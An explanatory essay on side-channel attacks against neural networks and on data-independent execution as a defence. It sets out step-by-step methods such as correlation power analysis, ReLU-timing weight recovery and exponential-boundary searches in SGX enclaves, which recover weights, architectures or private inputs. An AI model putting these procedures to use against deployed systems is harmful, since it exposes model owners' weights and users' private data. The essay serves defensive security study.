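# Data-independent execution as a defence against power and timing side channels in neural networks

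## What do power and timing reveal, and what does data-independent execution mean?

A side channel is information about a computation that escapes through physical effects, such as its duration or power draw, rather than its output. Cryptographers have long treated side channels as a threat because they can expose a secret key even when the cipher is mathematically sound. Neural networks run on the same kinds of chip and leak in the same ways. According to *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (Méndez Real and Salvador, 2021), researchers have been recovering the designs and parameters of networks through side channels since 2018.

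Data-independent execution is one possible defence. A program has this property if its sequence of operations, memory addresses and durations depends only on public facts, such as the sizes of a network's layers, and not on secret values. Many networks seem to come close to it without being designed for security, because they have a static computation graph, which is a list of operations and their sizes fixed before any input arrives. A healthy chest X-ray and a cancerous one go through the same multiplications in the same order, so someone measuring time or power should learn little about which X-ray went in.

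### Layers and their secrets

A neural network consists of layers, and a layer consists of neurons. Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, write the work of one neuron as

$$o = \phi\left(\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} x_i w_i + b\right)$$

Here the $x_i$ are the neuron's inputs, the $w_i$ are its weights (numbers learned in training), $b$ is a constant called the bias, and $\phi$ is the activation function. Hardware computes the sum with repeated multiply-accumulate operations. Each operation multiplies one input by its weight, adds the product to a running total and stores the total in a register. The activation function then transforms the total. ReLU, a very common choice, keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero.

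In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every input, so a layer with 784 inputs and 100 neurons needs 78,400 multiply-accumulates whatever the input values are. A convolutional layer, the usual kind for images, slides a small grid of weights across the picture, and its operation count also depends only on the sizes involved. Each layer passes its results to the next, and the last produces the answer. Running a trained network on a new input is called inference.

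Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide for AI services that handle private material, lists four things to protect, which are the model's inputs, outputs, weights and architecture. The guide equates architecture with the precise order and layout of the mathematical operations. Users, who may be submitting medical scans, want their inputs and outputs kept private, while the company that paid for the training wants to protect the weights and architecture. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a survey of physical attacks on neural networks, found that every published method for extracting weights either assumes the attacker already knows the architecture or extracts it first.

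Data-independent execution can at best protect a network's values, meaning its inputs, outputs and weights. It does not hide the architecture, because anyone who can follow the sequence of operations can read the architecture from it. *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020), a design for a secure neural-network chip, therefore treats the network's structure as public from the start.

### Who is watching

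The weakest observer is a remote client, who sends requests and times the replies. This gives one measurement per request, which can be enough to reveal private data. Aysu and Mirbagher Ajorpaz (2026) used only the end-to-end response time to infer private features that a service had looked up in its own records. Their attack targeted accelerators that skip multiplications by zero.

A spying program on the same machine can also work out which blocks of memory the victim has used. Processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small fast memory that several programs may share, and the time the spying program's own accesses take reveals which blocks the victim has touched. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, point to cloud services as the natural setting, because strangers there share processors and graphics chips. The operating system is especially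 well placed to spy in this way. Qu, Ateniese and colleagues (2026), in *TENNOR*, assume a hostile operating system that can track memory accesses to the individual cache line, even though the hardware encrypts the data.

An observer with physical access can instead attach a probe to a board's power line, or hold an antenna near the chip to pick up its electromagnetic emissions, which follow the same currents. Horváth and colleagues imagine a hospital employee fixing such a probe to a portable ultrasound machine to steal the neural network inside. An oscilloscope can take a hundred million samples a second, so this observer can see how the signal changes during a single inference, while the remote client can measure only the inference's total duration.

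Finally, an operator, or any software with sufficient permissions, can read the power sensors that manufacturers build into their products. Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, give the example of RAPL, Intel's interface for reporting a processor's energy use. Built-in sensors let an attacker measure power from software, without touching the machine.

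### A formal definition

Data-independent execution comes from cryptography, where programmers call code that runs this way constant-time. *Decompiling for Constant-Time Analysis* (Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2025) defines it by attaching an observation to each step of a program. When a step loads from memory, the observation is the address, and when a step branches, it is the condition that decides which of two paths the code takes. The full list of observations is the execution trace.

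The definition also needs a line between public and secret. Suppose a program takes a secret message and the message's length is public. Two inputs then count as indistinguishable if their lengths agree. A program is constant-time if indistinguishable inputs always produce identical traces. For a neural network, let $p$ stand for the public sizes and let $s$ and $s'$ be any two sets of secret values, inputs and weights together, that fit those sizes. With $T$ for the execution trace, the requirement is

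$$T(s, p) = T(s', p) \quad \text{for all } s, s'.$$

The model used by Arranz-Olmos and colleagues records addresses and branches. A guarantee about time also requires that no instruction take longer for some operands than for others, a condition Horváth and colleagues include in their description of the defence. So $T$ here also records how long each step took. These durations may vary between machines, but on the same machine in the same starting state they must not depend on the secret.

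A single conditional jump can violate data-independent execution, as happened with the reference code for ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on encryption keys. The code reads a secret message bit by bit and writes either 0 or 1665 for each bit. In one compiled version, the processor jumped over an instruction for one bit value and executed it for the other, so the path through the code revealed the message. A conditional-move instruction gives the same result without a jump.

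Qu and colleagues use a related term, oblivious, for a computation whose memory access pattern depends only on public information. The term covers where a program reads and writes, but not how long each operation takes.

Three other properties are easy to confuse with data independence. One is reproducible output. A program that skips every multiplication by zero returns the same answer each time it receives the same input, yet its running time reveals the number of zeros. Conversely, a program could add a random number to its final answer, so that its output varied between runs while its trace stayed the same. Arranz-Olmos and colleagues assume that programs are deterministic and require constant-time behaviour separately.

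Encryption is also a separate protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that inference arithmetic needs direct access to the numbers, so a system must decrypt them before multiplying them. Homomorphic encryption computes on numbers while they stay encrypted, but in 2025 they judged it not mature enough for AI inference at the necessary scale and speed. Encrypted memory hides the data a program reads but not the addresses it reads from. Hua and colleagues therefore encrypt everything that leaves their chip and separately require that timing and memory accesses not depend on the secrets.

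A third approach is to add random noise, such as delays of random length. *Beyond TVLA* (Mikulec, Breier and Hou, 2026) describes these delays as a common way to stop an attacker from lining up measurements. But an attacker can reduce the noise by averaging, because the random error in the mean of $n$ independent repetitions shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. If two secrets differ by one microsecond and the noise has a standard deviation of 100 microseconds, a million repetitions of each reduce the error in each mean to a tenth of a microsecond, which makes the difference clear. Noise therefore increases the number of repetitions an attack needs, but if the traces are equal, no number of repetitions will reveal a difference in duration.

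### What the definition does to power

Brosch and colleagues give the usual breakdown of a chip's power draw:

$$P_{\text{total}} = P_{\text{op}} + P_{\text{data}} + P_{\text{const}} + P_{\text{noise}}$$

The operation-dependent part, $P_{\text{op}}$, varies with which operation is running, because a multiplication and a memory load drive different circuits. The data-dependent part, $P_{\text{data}}$, varies with the values in those circuits, even when the operation stays the same. The constant part is always there, and the noise comes from the surroundings and the measuring equipment.

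The data-dependent part of the power exists because nearly all chips use CMOS, a technology in which transistors draw most of their switching power when they change state. Sanjaya and colleagues give the formula for this dynamic power as $\alpha C_L V_{DD}^2 f$, where $C_L$ is the electrical load, $V_{DD}$ the supply voltage, $f$ the clock frequency and $\alpha$ the fraction of the time that transistors are switching. The fraction $\alpha$ depends on the operation, which determines which circuits are active, and on the values, which determine how many bits in those circuits flip.

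Now apply the definition. If two secrets give the same execution trace, the same operation is running at every moment $t$, so $P_{\text{op}}$ is the same for both. $P_{\text{const}}$ is the same by assumption, and noise averages out. On average, then,

$$P_{\text{total}}(t; s) - P_{\text{total}}(t; s') = P_{\text{data}}(t; s) - P_{\text{data}}(t; s').$$

Data-independent execution removes the secret from the operation-dependent part of power consumption but leaves the data-dependent part unchanged. Cryptographers take this limit for granted. In lecture slides on countermeasures, Nagpal (2024) notes that constant-time code prevents cache and timing attacks but not power analysis. *Towards Automated Detection of Single-Trace Side-Channel Vulnerabilities in Constant-Time Cryptographic Code* (2023) states that any circuit not specifically designed to resist power attacks has data-dependent power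 consumption, though in a complex circuit the differences may be too slight to see in a single measurement.

The four-part sum is a model whose fit depends on the chip. *Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables* (2025) builds on a version that Mangard and colleagues fitted to one cryptographic device in 2007, and cautions that many devices behave differently. The argument here needs only the weaker assumption that power depends on the values as well as on the operation.

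### How an observer reads a power trace

A power trace is a series of power measurements taken while a program runs, whereas an execution trace records what the program did. Simple power analysis means inspecting one or a few power traces by eye for recognisable shapes. It relies mainly on differences between operations. Mohammadi and colleagues note that it can show where one layer ends and the next begins, which reveals part of the network's architecture. If a program branches on a secret, simple power analysis may also show which branch it took, a leak that data-independent execution prevents.

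Correlation power analysis goes after the data-dependent part, and needs many traces. Brosch and colleagues describe the procedure for an attacker who wants a weight and can choose or observe the inputs:

1. Pick an operation that combines something known with something secret, typically the multiplication of an input by a weight.
2. Record the power draw while the device processes many different inputs.
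3. For each possible weight (256 of them if a weight has eight bits), calculate the intermediate result that each input would have produced.
4. Convert those results into predicted power. One common model counts the ones in the binary number, its Hamming weight. Another counts the bits that change when a new value replaces an old one, the Hamming distance.
5. Calculate the correlation between predicted and measured power for each guess. The guess with the largest correlation, positive or negative, is taken as the weight.

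A small example shows why this works even when the operation is fixed. Suppose a register starts at zero each time and then receives the product of a secret weight and a known input, which is first 5 and then 11. If the weight is 3, the products are 15 and 33, or 1111 and 100001 in binary, with four ones and two. If the weight is 5, they are 25 and 55, or 11001 and 110111, with three ones and five. Power should therefore fall from the first input to the second if the weight is 3, and rise if it is 5. The instruction and its duration are the same in every case. Real measurements are far noisier, so an attacker needs many traces to tell which guess is right. An attacker who already knows the weights can also use the method to test guesses about the input.

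Before anyone attempts an attack, a tester can ask whether the measurements depend on the data at all. The standard tool is Welch's $t$-test, which compares the means of two groups of measurements. In a fixed-versus-fixed test each group uses one particular input; in a fixed-versus-random test one group uses a single input and the other uses random ones. With $n$ measurements in each group, means $\overline{X}$ and $\overline{Y}$, and sample variances $S_x^2$ and $S_y^2$, the statistic is

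$$t = \frac{\overline{X} - \overline{Y}}{\sqrt{S_x^2/n + S_y^2/n}}.$$

By convention, testers declare a leak when $|t|$ exceeds 4.5. Mikulec and colleagues calculate that chance alone would produce a value that large about 6.8 times in a million. The test works equally well on durations and on power measured at a given instant.

Whether the test detects a leak depends heavily on the sample size. If the two means differ by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, $t$ should reach 4.5 at around 4,000 measurements per group; if they differ by a hundredth, it takes around 400,000. *Rosita++* (2021) therefore points out that a pass holds only for the inputs and the number of traces that the tester used. The same paper warns that the test can also report leaks that don't exist, because the threshold assumes a single test. A power trace with a million sample points should cross 4.5 about seven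 times by chance. The test also compares only means, so it can miss a secret that changes the spread of the measurements but not their average. *Rosita* (2019) notes that a positive result gives little indication of whether anyone could exploit the leak.

### The claim in its strongest form

The case for fixed networks can now be put as strongly as possible: *if a network has a static computation graph and runs on hardware that does not skip zeros, neither its timing nor its power draw tells an observer anything useful about the data.*

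Hua and colleagues assert the timing half of this claim for neural-network accelerators. They write that memory accesses and execution times do not depend on the input values, provided the chip does no dynamic pruning, which means skipping work during a run depending on the values being processed. On that basis they call their design secure against memory and timing side channels, but they explicitly exclude power and electromagnetic emissions from their analysis. The timing half holds only if the actual machine executes the graph's fixed list of operations as a fixed sequence of instructions, addresses and durations.

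Equal execution traces do not make $P_{\text{data}}$ equal, so the claim that data-independent execution protects against power side channels needs an extra premise. The data-dependent part of the power must be too small, or too thoroughly mixed with the activity of the rest of the chip, for a realistic observer to extract anything from it. Whether this holds depends on the particular circuits and measuring equipment, and no property of the computation graph can establish it.

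## Why does a fixed computation graph take away most of the timing signal?

A computation graph lists operations, but only a machine running them takes time. To see how the list constrains the time, consider the program for one fully connected layer with $N$ inputs and $M$ neurons. It has an outer loop that counts $j$ from 0 to $M-1$, one step per neuron, and an inner loop that counts $i$ from 0 to $N-1$. Each inner step loads input $x_i$ and weight $w_{ji}$, multiplies them and adds the product to the running total. The argument that this program's duration reveals nothing about the data has three premises:

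1. The loop bounds are layer sizes. The loops end after $M$ and $N$ steps, whatever numbers they have processed.
2. The addresses come from the loop counters. If the inputs start at address $A$, the weights start at address $B$ and each number fills one byte, the program reads addresses $A+i$ and $B+jN+i$. Neither formula contains an input or a weight.
3. The time a multiply-add takes does not depend on the numbers it multiplies.

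Qu and colleagues include the conditions on loops and addresses in their definition of an oblivious program. On the simplest machine, where every multiply-add takes $c$ clock cycles and finishing off a neuron takes $e$, a network with layers $l = 1, 2, \dots$ takes

$$t = \sum_l M_l\,(N_l\,c + e)$$

cycles, which is a function of the layer sizes alone.

Real processors are messier. A load is fast if the data is already in the cache and slow if it is not, so two identical multiply-adds can take different times. The argument still works. Let $m_k$ stand for everything in the machine that affects timing at step $k$, such as which blocks are in the cache and which circuits are busy. The duration $\tau_k$ of the step, and the state it leaves behind, depend on $m_k$, on the operation $o_k$ and on the address $a_k$:

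$$(\tau_k,\; m_{k+1}) = F(m_k, o_k, a_k).$$

Suppose a machine processes two images from the same starting state, using the same operations at the same addresses. Then $\tau_0$ and $m_1$ are the same for both, so $\tau_1$ and $m_2$ are too, and so on to the last step. If the cache makes step 500 slow, it does so for every image. Other programs can disturb the starting state, but the noise this adds doesn't depend on the image.

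The result depends on $F$ not taking the data values as an argument. If a multiplier finishes early when an operand is zero, $F$ depends on the values, and the durations can differ from that step on. The result is also in clock cycles, so converting it to seconds requires a clock speed that does not depend on the data.

Most of a typical network meets the premises about loops and addresses. In *Privado*, which describes a system for running networks privately in the cloud, Grover, Tople and colleagues (2018) found that deep-learning models make very few data-dependent memory accesses. The exceptions they exploited were activation functions written as branches.

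### Counting the operations

A small network for reading handwritten digits might take an image of 28 × 28 pixels, pass the 784 pixel values to 128 neurons, and pass those neurons' outputs to 10 more, one for each digit. It performs

$$784 \times 128 + 128 \times 10 = 100{,}352 + 1{,}280 = 101{,}632$$

multiply-adds. A blank image takes 101,632, and so does a page of scribble. At one multiply-add per cycle and 100 million cycles a second, either takes about 1.02 milliseconds.

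A convolutional layer with $k \times k$ grids of weights reads $C_{\text{in}}$ images (called channels) and produces $C_{\text{out}}$ new ones of $H \times W$ pixels. Each output pixel needs $k^2 C_{\text{in}}$ multiply-adds, so the layer needs $C_{\text{out}} H W C_{\text{in}} k^2$, whatever the pixels' values. *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* (Lomet, Salvador and colleagues, 2025) targets a digit reader whose first layer turns one 28 × 28 image into 16 channels of 24 × 24. Those shapes fit a 5 × 5 grid that moves one pixel at a time, which makes $16 \times 24 \times 24 \times 25 = 230{,}400$ multiply-adds. The next convolution turns 16 channels of 12 × 12 into 16 of 8 × 8 and needs 409,600.

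Attention is the characteristic operation of the transformer, the kind of network behind language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of $d$ numbers. Attention lets every token draw on every other. With $\ell$ tokens, the layer first multiplies each token by three weight matrices and later by a fourth, which takes $4\ell d^2$ multiply-adds in all. Comparing every token with every token takes another $\ell^2 d$, and combining the results takes $\ell^2 d$ again:

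$$4\ell d^2 + 2\ell^2 d.$$

For 200 tokens and $d = 512$ this comes to 250,675,200. Any two texts of 200 tokens need the same number of operations, but a text of 100 tokens needs 115,097,600, less than half as many. The timing argument therefore applies to a transformer only if the number of tokens is public, or if the program pads every text to the same length.

### Machines with a fixed schedule

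Google's TPU multiplies matrices on a systolic array, a grid of multiply-accumulate units that pass numbers to adjacent units in a regular rhythm. *Evolution, Challenges, and Optimization in Computer Architecture* (2024) contrasts this with ordinary processors and graphics chips, which reorder work as they run, and states that the array's execution time for a given input size is the same for all data values. The paper bases this claim on the TPU's design and gives no measurements to support it.

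Groq's Tensor Streaming Processor goes further. It has no caches, no hardware scheduler and no arbiters, the circuits that decide which request goes first when two collide. The compiler, the software that translates a program for the chip, must therefore choose the exact cycle in which each operation starts. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TauLang*, a programming language for such chips, give the condition for one operation $P$ to pass its result to another operation $C$:

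$$s_P + w_P + 1 + h = s_C + r_C.$$

The left side is the cycle in which the result arrives. It adds the start cycle $s_P$ of the first operation, the delay $w_P$ until that operation writes its result, one more cycle, and the $h$ cycles the result takes to travel across the chip. The right side is the cycle in which $C$ reads its operand, $r_C$ cycles after it starts in cycle $s_C$. If the two sides differ by even one cycle, $C$ reads the wrong number and the chip reports no error.

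Yang and colleagues aim for speed and make no security claim, but their equation requires each operation to take the same time whatever its operands. If an operation took one cycle longer for some operands than for others, no schedule could be right for both, and the program would give wrong answers. On an ordinary processor, a program with a variable-time multiplication still gives correct answers, so the leak may go unnoticed for years. The guarantee of fixed timing covers only what happens on the chip between the start and end of a program, not the server that receives requests and decides when to run them.

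### Designs that rely on the argument

GuardNN, the secure accelerator from Hua and colleagues, uses fixed timing to reduce how much of the system a user has to trust. An accelerator is normally controlled by a general-purpose processor running a large and complicated body of software. GuardNN is designed to protect the data even if that processor is hostile and issues any instructions in any order. No instruction outputs secrets unencrypted, and the design requires each instruction's duration to be independent of secret values. A hostile processor can still corrupt the result, but it can't learn the data. If durations depended on the data, it could choose the instructions that leaked most and time them.

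The designers built a prototype on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a customer can rewire, and ran four image-recognition networks on it. Encryption slowed the networks by at most 3.1%. The paper reports no test of whether the prototype's timing varies with the data, so the claim that an observer can learn nothing about inputs or weights from timing rests on the reasoning about static graphs. Timing does vary between networks. Loading the weights took 2.2 milliseconds for GoogleNet, 8.0 for ResNet, 19.5 for AlexNet and 43.3 for VGG, so anyone timing that step could tell the four apart.

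The same group found a second use for regularity. Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *MgX*, made memory encryption cheaper by predicting the accelerator's writes. The usual method encrypts a block of data $U$ by combining it with a pad of random-looking bits:

$$V = U \oplus \mathrm{AES}_k(\text{address} \,\|\, \text{version}).$$

Here $\oplus$ flips the bits of $U$ wherever the pad has a one, AES is a standard cipher, $k$ is its key and $\|$ joins two numbers end to end. The version number must change each time the chip writes to an address, because reusing a pad would leak information. A general-purpose processor cannot predict how often a program will write to each address, so it keeps a version number for every block in memory, plus a tree of checksums to protect the version numbers from tampering. In Intel's SGX, the version numbers alone add 11% to storage and memory traffic.

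A neural-network accelerator's memory writes are predictable. If it writes each layer's output once per image, the version number needed to decrypt that output can be the image's number followed by the layer's number. The accelerator then needs two small counters and stores no version numbers in outside memory. In simulations, MgX, which uses this method, slowed networks by less than 1%, compared with 20–30% for general-purpose protection. That MgX works is practical evidence that the accelerator's writes follow a schedule, since data can't be decrypted with the wrong version number. It is weaker evidence of secrecy, because MgX also works with dynamic pruning, where the number of memory accesses varies from image to image.

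*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) proposes fixing the computation graph in hardware, with chips that each run a single language model and have its weights built into the circuitry. To multiply by 0.375, for example, the circuit shifts the input's binary digits right by two places, shifts a copy right by three, and adds the results, because 0.375 is a quarter plus an eighth. This takes one 16-gate adder, whereas a general multiplier takes about 250 gates. The chip has no program counter, instruction fetch or branch predictor, so there is no program whose path could depend on a secret.

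Li's security claim concerns theft of the weights. Li estimates that copying them from a graphics chip's memory costs about $2,000, while reading them off the hardwired chip under a microscope would cost more than $50,000. Li makes no claim about timing, and a fixed chip would not rule out timing leaks, because almost 99% of the time an observer measured would come from the ordinary computer that handles attention. By the proposal's figures, the chip would spend 64 microseconds on each token and the computer at least 5 milliseconds.

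Li concedes that static weights produce repeatable power signatures, and that an attacker with physical access could recover them statistically from traces covering millions of cycles. Hardwiring may make this worse. In an ordinary accelerator, every weight passes through the same multiplier, so weights affect only the data-dependent part of power. In Li's design, each weight has its own arrangement of adders, and a weight close to zero has no circuit at all, so the weights also determine which circuits exist to draw power. Li suggests masking and added noise, which would add 10–20% to chip area and power. How much leaks in practice is unknown, because Li has tested the idea only with simulations and FPGA prototypes and has not manufactured the chip.

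### What a fixed graph gives away

If running time depends only on a network's sizes, an observer can still use it to learn about those sizes. Suppose the observer knows that a network has 784 inputs, 10 outputs and one hidden layer of unknown size $h$. The network performs $784h + 10h = 794h$ multiply-adds. If the observer works out from the running time that there were 101,632 multiply-adds, they can divide by 794 to get $h = 128$.

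The total number of multiply-adds often fits more than one network. A network with two hidden layers, of 78 and 460 neurons, also performs exactly 101,632. But simple power analysis can separate the layers, and the two designs divide the total differently. The first splits it into 100,352 and 1,280, while the one with two hidden layers splits it into 61,152, 35,880 and 4,600. Mohammadi and colleagues describe attacks that identify types of layer from the shape of the trace, then infer grid sizes and neuron counts from how long each layer lasts. This is harder on parallel hardware such as FPGAs, where work from several layers can overlap.

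Even a remote client can do something similar to a language model. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, sent long prompts to models and measured the time until the first token of the reply. For a model with $L$ layers they approximated that time as

$$T \approx \beta L \ell^2 d + \alpha.$$

This keeps only the part of attention's computation that grows with the square of prompt length, which dominates when prompts are long enough. They estimated $\beta$ and $\alpha$ from open models, obtained $d$ separately, using the probabilities the service reports for its output tokens, and solved for $L$.

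Given the correct $d$, Ellis and colleagues' estimates of depth and total parameter count were off by about 50% on average for models with at least 3 billion parameters, and often by more than 100% for smaller ones. The Qwen 3.5 family needed a different $\beta$ from the rest. The timing step used only 10 million tokens, while estimating $d$ took hundreds of billions. The attacker must also be able to calibrate the serving system's speed, and Ellis and colleagues did not test the method across different serving systems.

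Power sensors identify a model more precisely when the attacker already has a list of candidates. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) considers a cloud customer who shares a graphics chip with a victim. The cloud provider can divide the chip's memory and processors between them, but the power and temperature sensors measure the whole chip, and software can read them without administrator rights. The researchers ran each transformer repeatedly for 120 seconds on an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre chip, and read the sensors seven times a second. They collected 100 traces per model, trained a classifier on 80 and tested it on the other 20.

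In tests on nine custom transformers, the classifier always identified the correct number of attention heads, the parallel units into which a transformer divides attention. It then identified the number of layers with 96–100% accuracy. For eight published language models from four families, it identified the family with an average accuracy of 89%, compared with 50% for always guessing the largest family. It also distinguished the four T5 models in the set without error. Average accuracy for the family stayed at about 89% when a second job ran alongside the model on the chip.

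The sensors take seven readings a second, which is far too slow to follow individual multiplications. They pick up how heavily each model loads the chip over many runs, which differs consistently between models. But the classifier can only choose among models in its training set, so it could not describe a new design. If a company runs a published model, identifying it may be all an attacker needs. The experiment doesn't show whether an attacker could work out an unusual private design. NVIDIA told the researchers that operators should switch off the sensor readings in more security-sensitive settings, including chips divided between customers.

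Lomet and colleagues measured at a much finer timescale and tried to recover a different part of the design. They ran the five-layer digit reader on an FPGA as a dataflow accelerator, in which every layer has its own circuits and all the layers work at once on different images. The attacker knew the network but not how many hardware units worked in parallel (one, two, four or eight times a baseline) or whether the hardware used four-bit or six-bit numbers. Attackers usually need to know such things before they can extract weights through power analysis. A circuit on the same FPGA sampled the power 100 million times a second.

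The researchers recorded 800 traces for each of the eight combinations. A pattern in the trace repeated faster in proportion to the number of parallel units. A classifier identified the parallelism with 99.7% accuracy and the number of bits with about 94% from a single new trace lasting about 1.3 milliseconds. After averaging four traces, it got both right 99.96% of the time. As in Energon, the attacker chose from a closed list, here of eight designs.

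Lomet and colleagues could not control the images, so the four traces they averaged came from four different ones. Averaging blurred whatever depended on the image and left the fixed schedule, which all the runs had in common. A network that treats every input alike repeats the same signature on every run, so the regularity that protects the inputs also makes the architecture easier to read from the traces.

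An attacker does not always have to touch the machine, either. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) reports detecting a graphics chip's electromagnetic emissions through glass from 100 centimetres away, and presents exploratory evidence that these emissions leak the design settings of language models.

GuardNN, MgX and Privado accept this loss and treat the architecture as public. For a company that wants to keep it secret, Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest preparing several variants of a network that give similar answers and choosing one at random for each inference. The choice does not depend on the input, so it would not make timing depend on the data. They did not test the idea, and an attacker who collected enough traces might sort them by variant and identify each variant.

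## Which ordinary layers and instructions still run differently on different data?

A static computation graph may list "apply ReLU to 128 numbers" as one step, but a programmer has to write code for that step, a compiler translates the code into instructions, and circuits carry them out. At each of these stages, the data can affect which instructions run, which addresses they use or how long they take, even though the graph never changes. The multiply-adds that make up most of a network largely avoid this problem, and the leaks come mainly from the small operations between them, from arithmetic that cheap processors perform in software, and from tables that a network reads at an address set by its input.

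### Branches in ReLU and max-pooling

The obvious way to program ReLU is to branch on the sign of the input, so the processor runs different instructions for negative and positive inputs. In *Leaky Nets*, Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021) timed ReLU on the ATmega328P, the 8-bit chip on the Arduino Uno board, and found that it took longer for negative inputs. The duration also depended on the sign on two other small processors, an Arm Cortex-M0+ and a custom RISC-V chip.

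An attacker who can choose the inputs can work out a neuron's weights from the sign of its total, even though the sign is only one bit. One of the neurons in the paper has a bias of 108 and whole-number weights between −8 and 7. If the attacker sets every input to zero except one whose weight is −3, and raises that input $x$ step by step, the total is $108 - 3x$. The timing changes when the total reaches zero, at $x = 36$. For the neuron's other negative weights, the timing changes at 108, 18, 16 and 14. Only a bias of 108 fits all five values, and once the attacker knows the bias, they can calculate each weight from the input value at which the timing changed. For positive weights, the attacker first makes the total negative by raising an input with a known negative weight.

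On a two-layer digit classifier, this method recovered integer weights exactly. A version for floating-point weights had errors below 1%. The attack requires the duration of each individual ReLU, which Maji and colleagues obtained by locating the operation in a power trace, and a remote client could not do this.

Their repair computes ReLU without a branch. For an 8-bit number $x$,

$$\text{out} = \lnot(x \gg 7) \wedge x.$$

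Shifting right by seven places fills all eight positions with copies of the sign bit, which is 1 for a negative number. Inverting the result gives a mask of eight zeros for a negative number and eight ones otherwise. The last step keeps the bits of $x$ wherever the mask has a one. The same instructions therefore leave 123 unchanged and turn −123 into 0. This fix made ReLU slower for whole numbers but faster for floating-point numbers, which had needed a slow comparison.

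Max-pooling has a similar branch. It shrinks an image by replacing each small window of numbers with the largest of them. The usual code goes through the window and overwrites the stored maximum whenever it finds a larger number. It writes four times for a window containing 1, 2, 3, 4 in that order, but only once for 4, 3, 2, 1.

Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2023), in *Whispering MLaaS*, traced a timing leak in PyTorch, a popular neural-network library, to this branch. They ran a small convolutional network in PyTorch 1.9.1 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used a $t$-test to compare the running times for each pair of classes. On an Intel Xeon processor, total inference time distinguished 42 of the 45 pairs. The separate times for the two max-pooling layers distinguished 43 and 40 pairs. Times for average pooling, which has no such branch, distinguished fewer than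 half.

They then trained a classifier to predict the class from the timings, and it was right 99.35% of the time. Each guess used 100 images from one class, each timed 500 times, or 50,000 inferences, so the result doesn't mean that timing a single request reveals what is in the photograph. In a harder test, a spy logged into the same server and timed a victim's process while other processes shared the core. Accuracy was 91% with four processes in all and 83% with eight. The victim still had to submit images from one class repeatedly, and Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that the attack doesn't work on mixed inputs. A clinic that submits its positive scans as one batch would therefore be more exposed than one that submits scans as patients arrive.

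Training the network with differential privacy, which adds noise to hide whether any one record was in the training data, did not help. The noise changes the weights but leaves the branch in place, and the classifier was still right 99.2% of the time.

Shukla and colleagues' repair stores the old maximum and the new number side by side, then uses the result of comparing them to choose which to read. The classifier's accuracy fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. But 7 of the 45 pairs were still distinguishable in one max-pooling layer and 14 in the other. Shukla and colleagues treat anything below half as chance, although a threshold of 4.5 should produce almost no false alarms in that many comparisons. Either some leak remained or the machine's speed drifted between measurements. The repair also replaces a secret-dependent branch with a secret-dependent address. The two stored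 numbers will usually share a cache line, so the time should hardly differ, but the code does not meet the strict definition of constant-time. Meta, which develops PyTorch, accepted the researchers' report as valid in 2022 and said its team might make changes.

### Repairing the branches automatically

A conditional move avoids both the branch and the secret-dependent address. Privado, a system from Grover and colleagues, inserts these instructions automatically. It can do this because nearly all secret-dependent branches in neural-network code follow a pattern they call assign-or-nothing, where the code either assigns a value to a variable or does nothing. In Torch, an older library, they found the pattern in 15 of 18 activation functions, in max-pooling and in the final search for the most probable class. Fully connected and convolutional layers need no changes because their memory accesses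 are already the same for every input.

Privado's converter marks the inputs and weights as secret, follows them through the source code and lists every branch that depends on them. It then rewrites each branch so that the program loads both candidate values into registers, compares them, selects one with a conditional move and stores the result, even when the value stays the same. This added about 1% to the running time on average. Grover and colleagues recorded the instructions and addresses for their test inputs on 11 networks and found no differences after the repair.

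Privado runs networks inside an enclave, a region of memory that Intel's SGX technology encrypts and keeps the operating system from reading. But the operating system still manages memory in pages, usually of 4 kilobytes, and can see which page the enclave needs next. This can reveal which way each ReLU branch went, which was a good reason to remove the branches. Using the pattern from the last ReLU layer, a simple classifier identified encrypted handwritten digits with 97% accuracy and CIFAR-10 photographs with 71%, compared with 99% and 79% for the networks themselves. These figures assume that the attacker sees the complete memory trace, but only one run per image is needed.

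### Special cases in sigmoid and tanh

Two other common activation functions are sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, whose output lies between 0 and 1, and tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. The library code that computes $e^x$ often contains conditions, although the formulas for sigmoid and tanh do not. Grover and colleagues concluded from the formulas that neither function has input-dependent memory accesses.

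Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) found in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* that the exponential function in SGX's mathematics library can finish in 11 ways, depending on its input. For inputs above about 88.72, for example, the result is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number, and the function returns after only 17 instructions. A hostile operating system can count the instructions with SGX-Step, a tool that interrupts an enclave after each one.

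Suppose a neuron applies the exponential to $wx + b$, and the attacker chooses $x$. A binary search finds the input $x_1$ at which the result becomes too large, and another finds the input $x_2$ at which it becomes too small to represent:

$$w x_1 + b \approx 88.72, \qquad w x_2 + b \approx -103.97.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $w \approx 192.69/(x_1 - x_2)$, and either equation then gives $b$. A neuron with 11 inputs has 12 unknowns, so solving for them takes 12 equations.

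Spielman and colleagues tried this on a network that predicts insurance costs. It ran in an enclave using TensorFlow Lite Micro, a library for very small devices. Its first layer had 11 inputs and 100 neurons, so it had 1,200 weights and biases. They used 20 search steps per equation, or about 24,000 runs plus some calibration, and the average error was below 1%.

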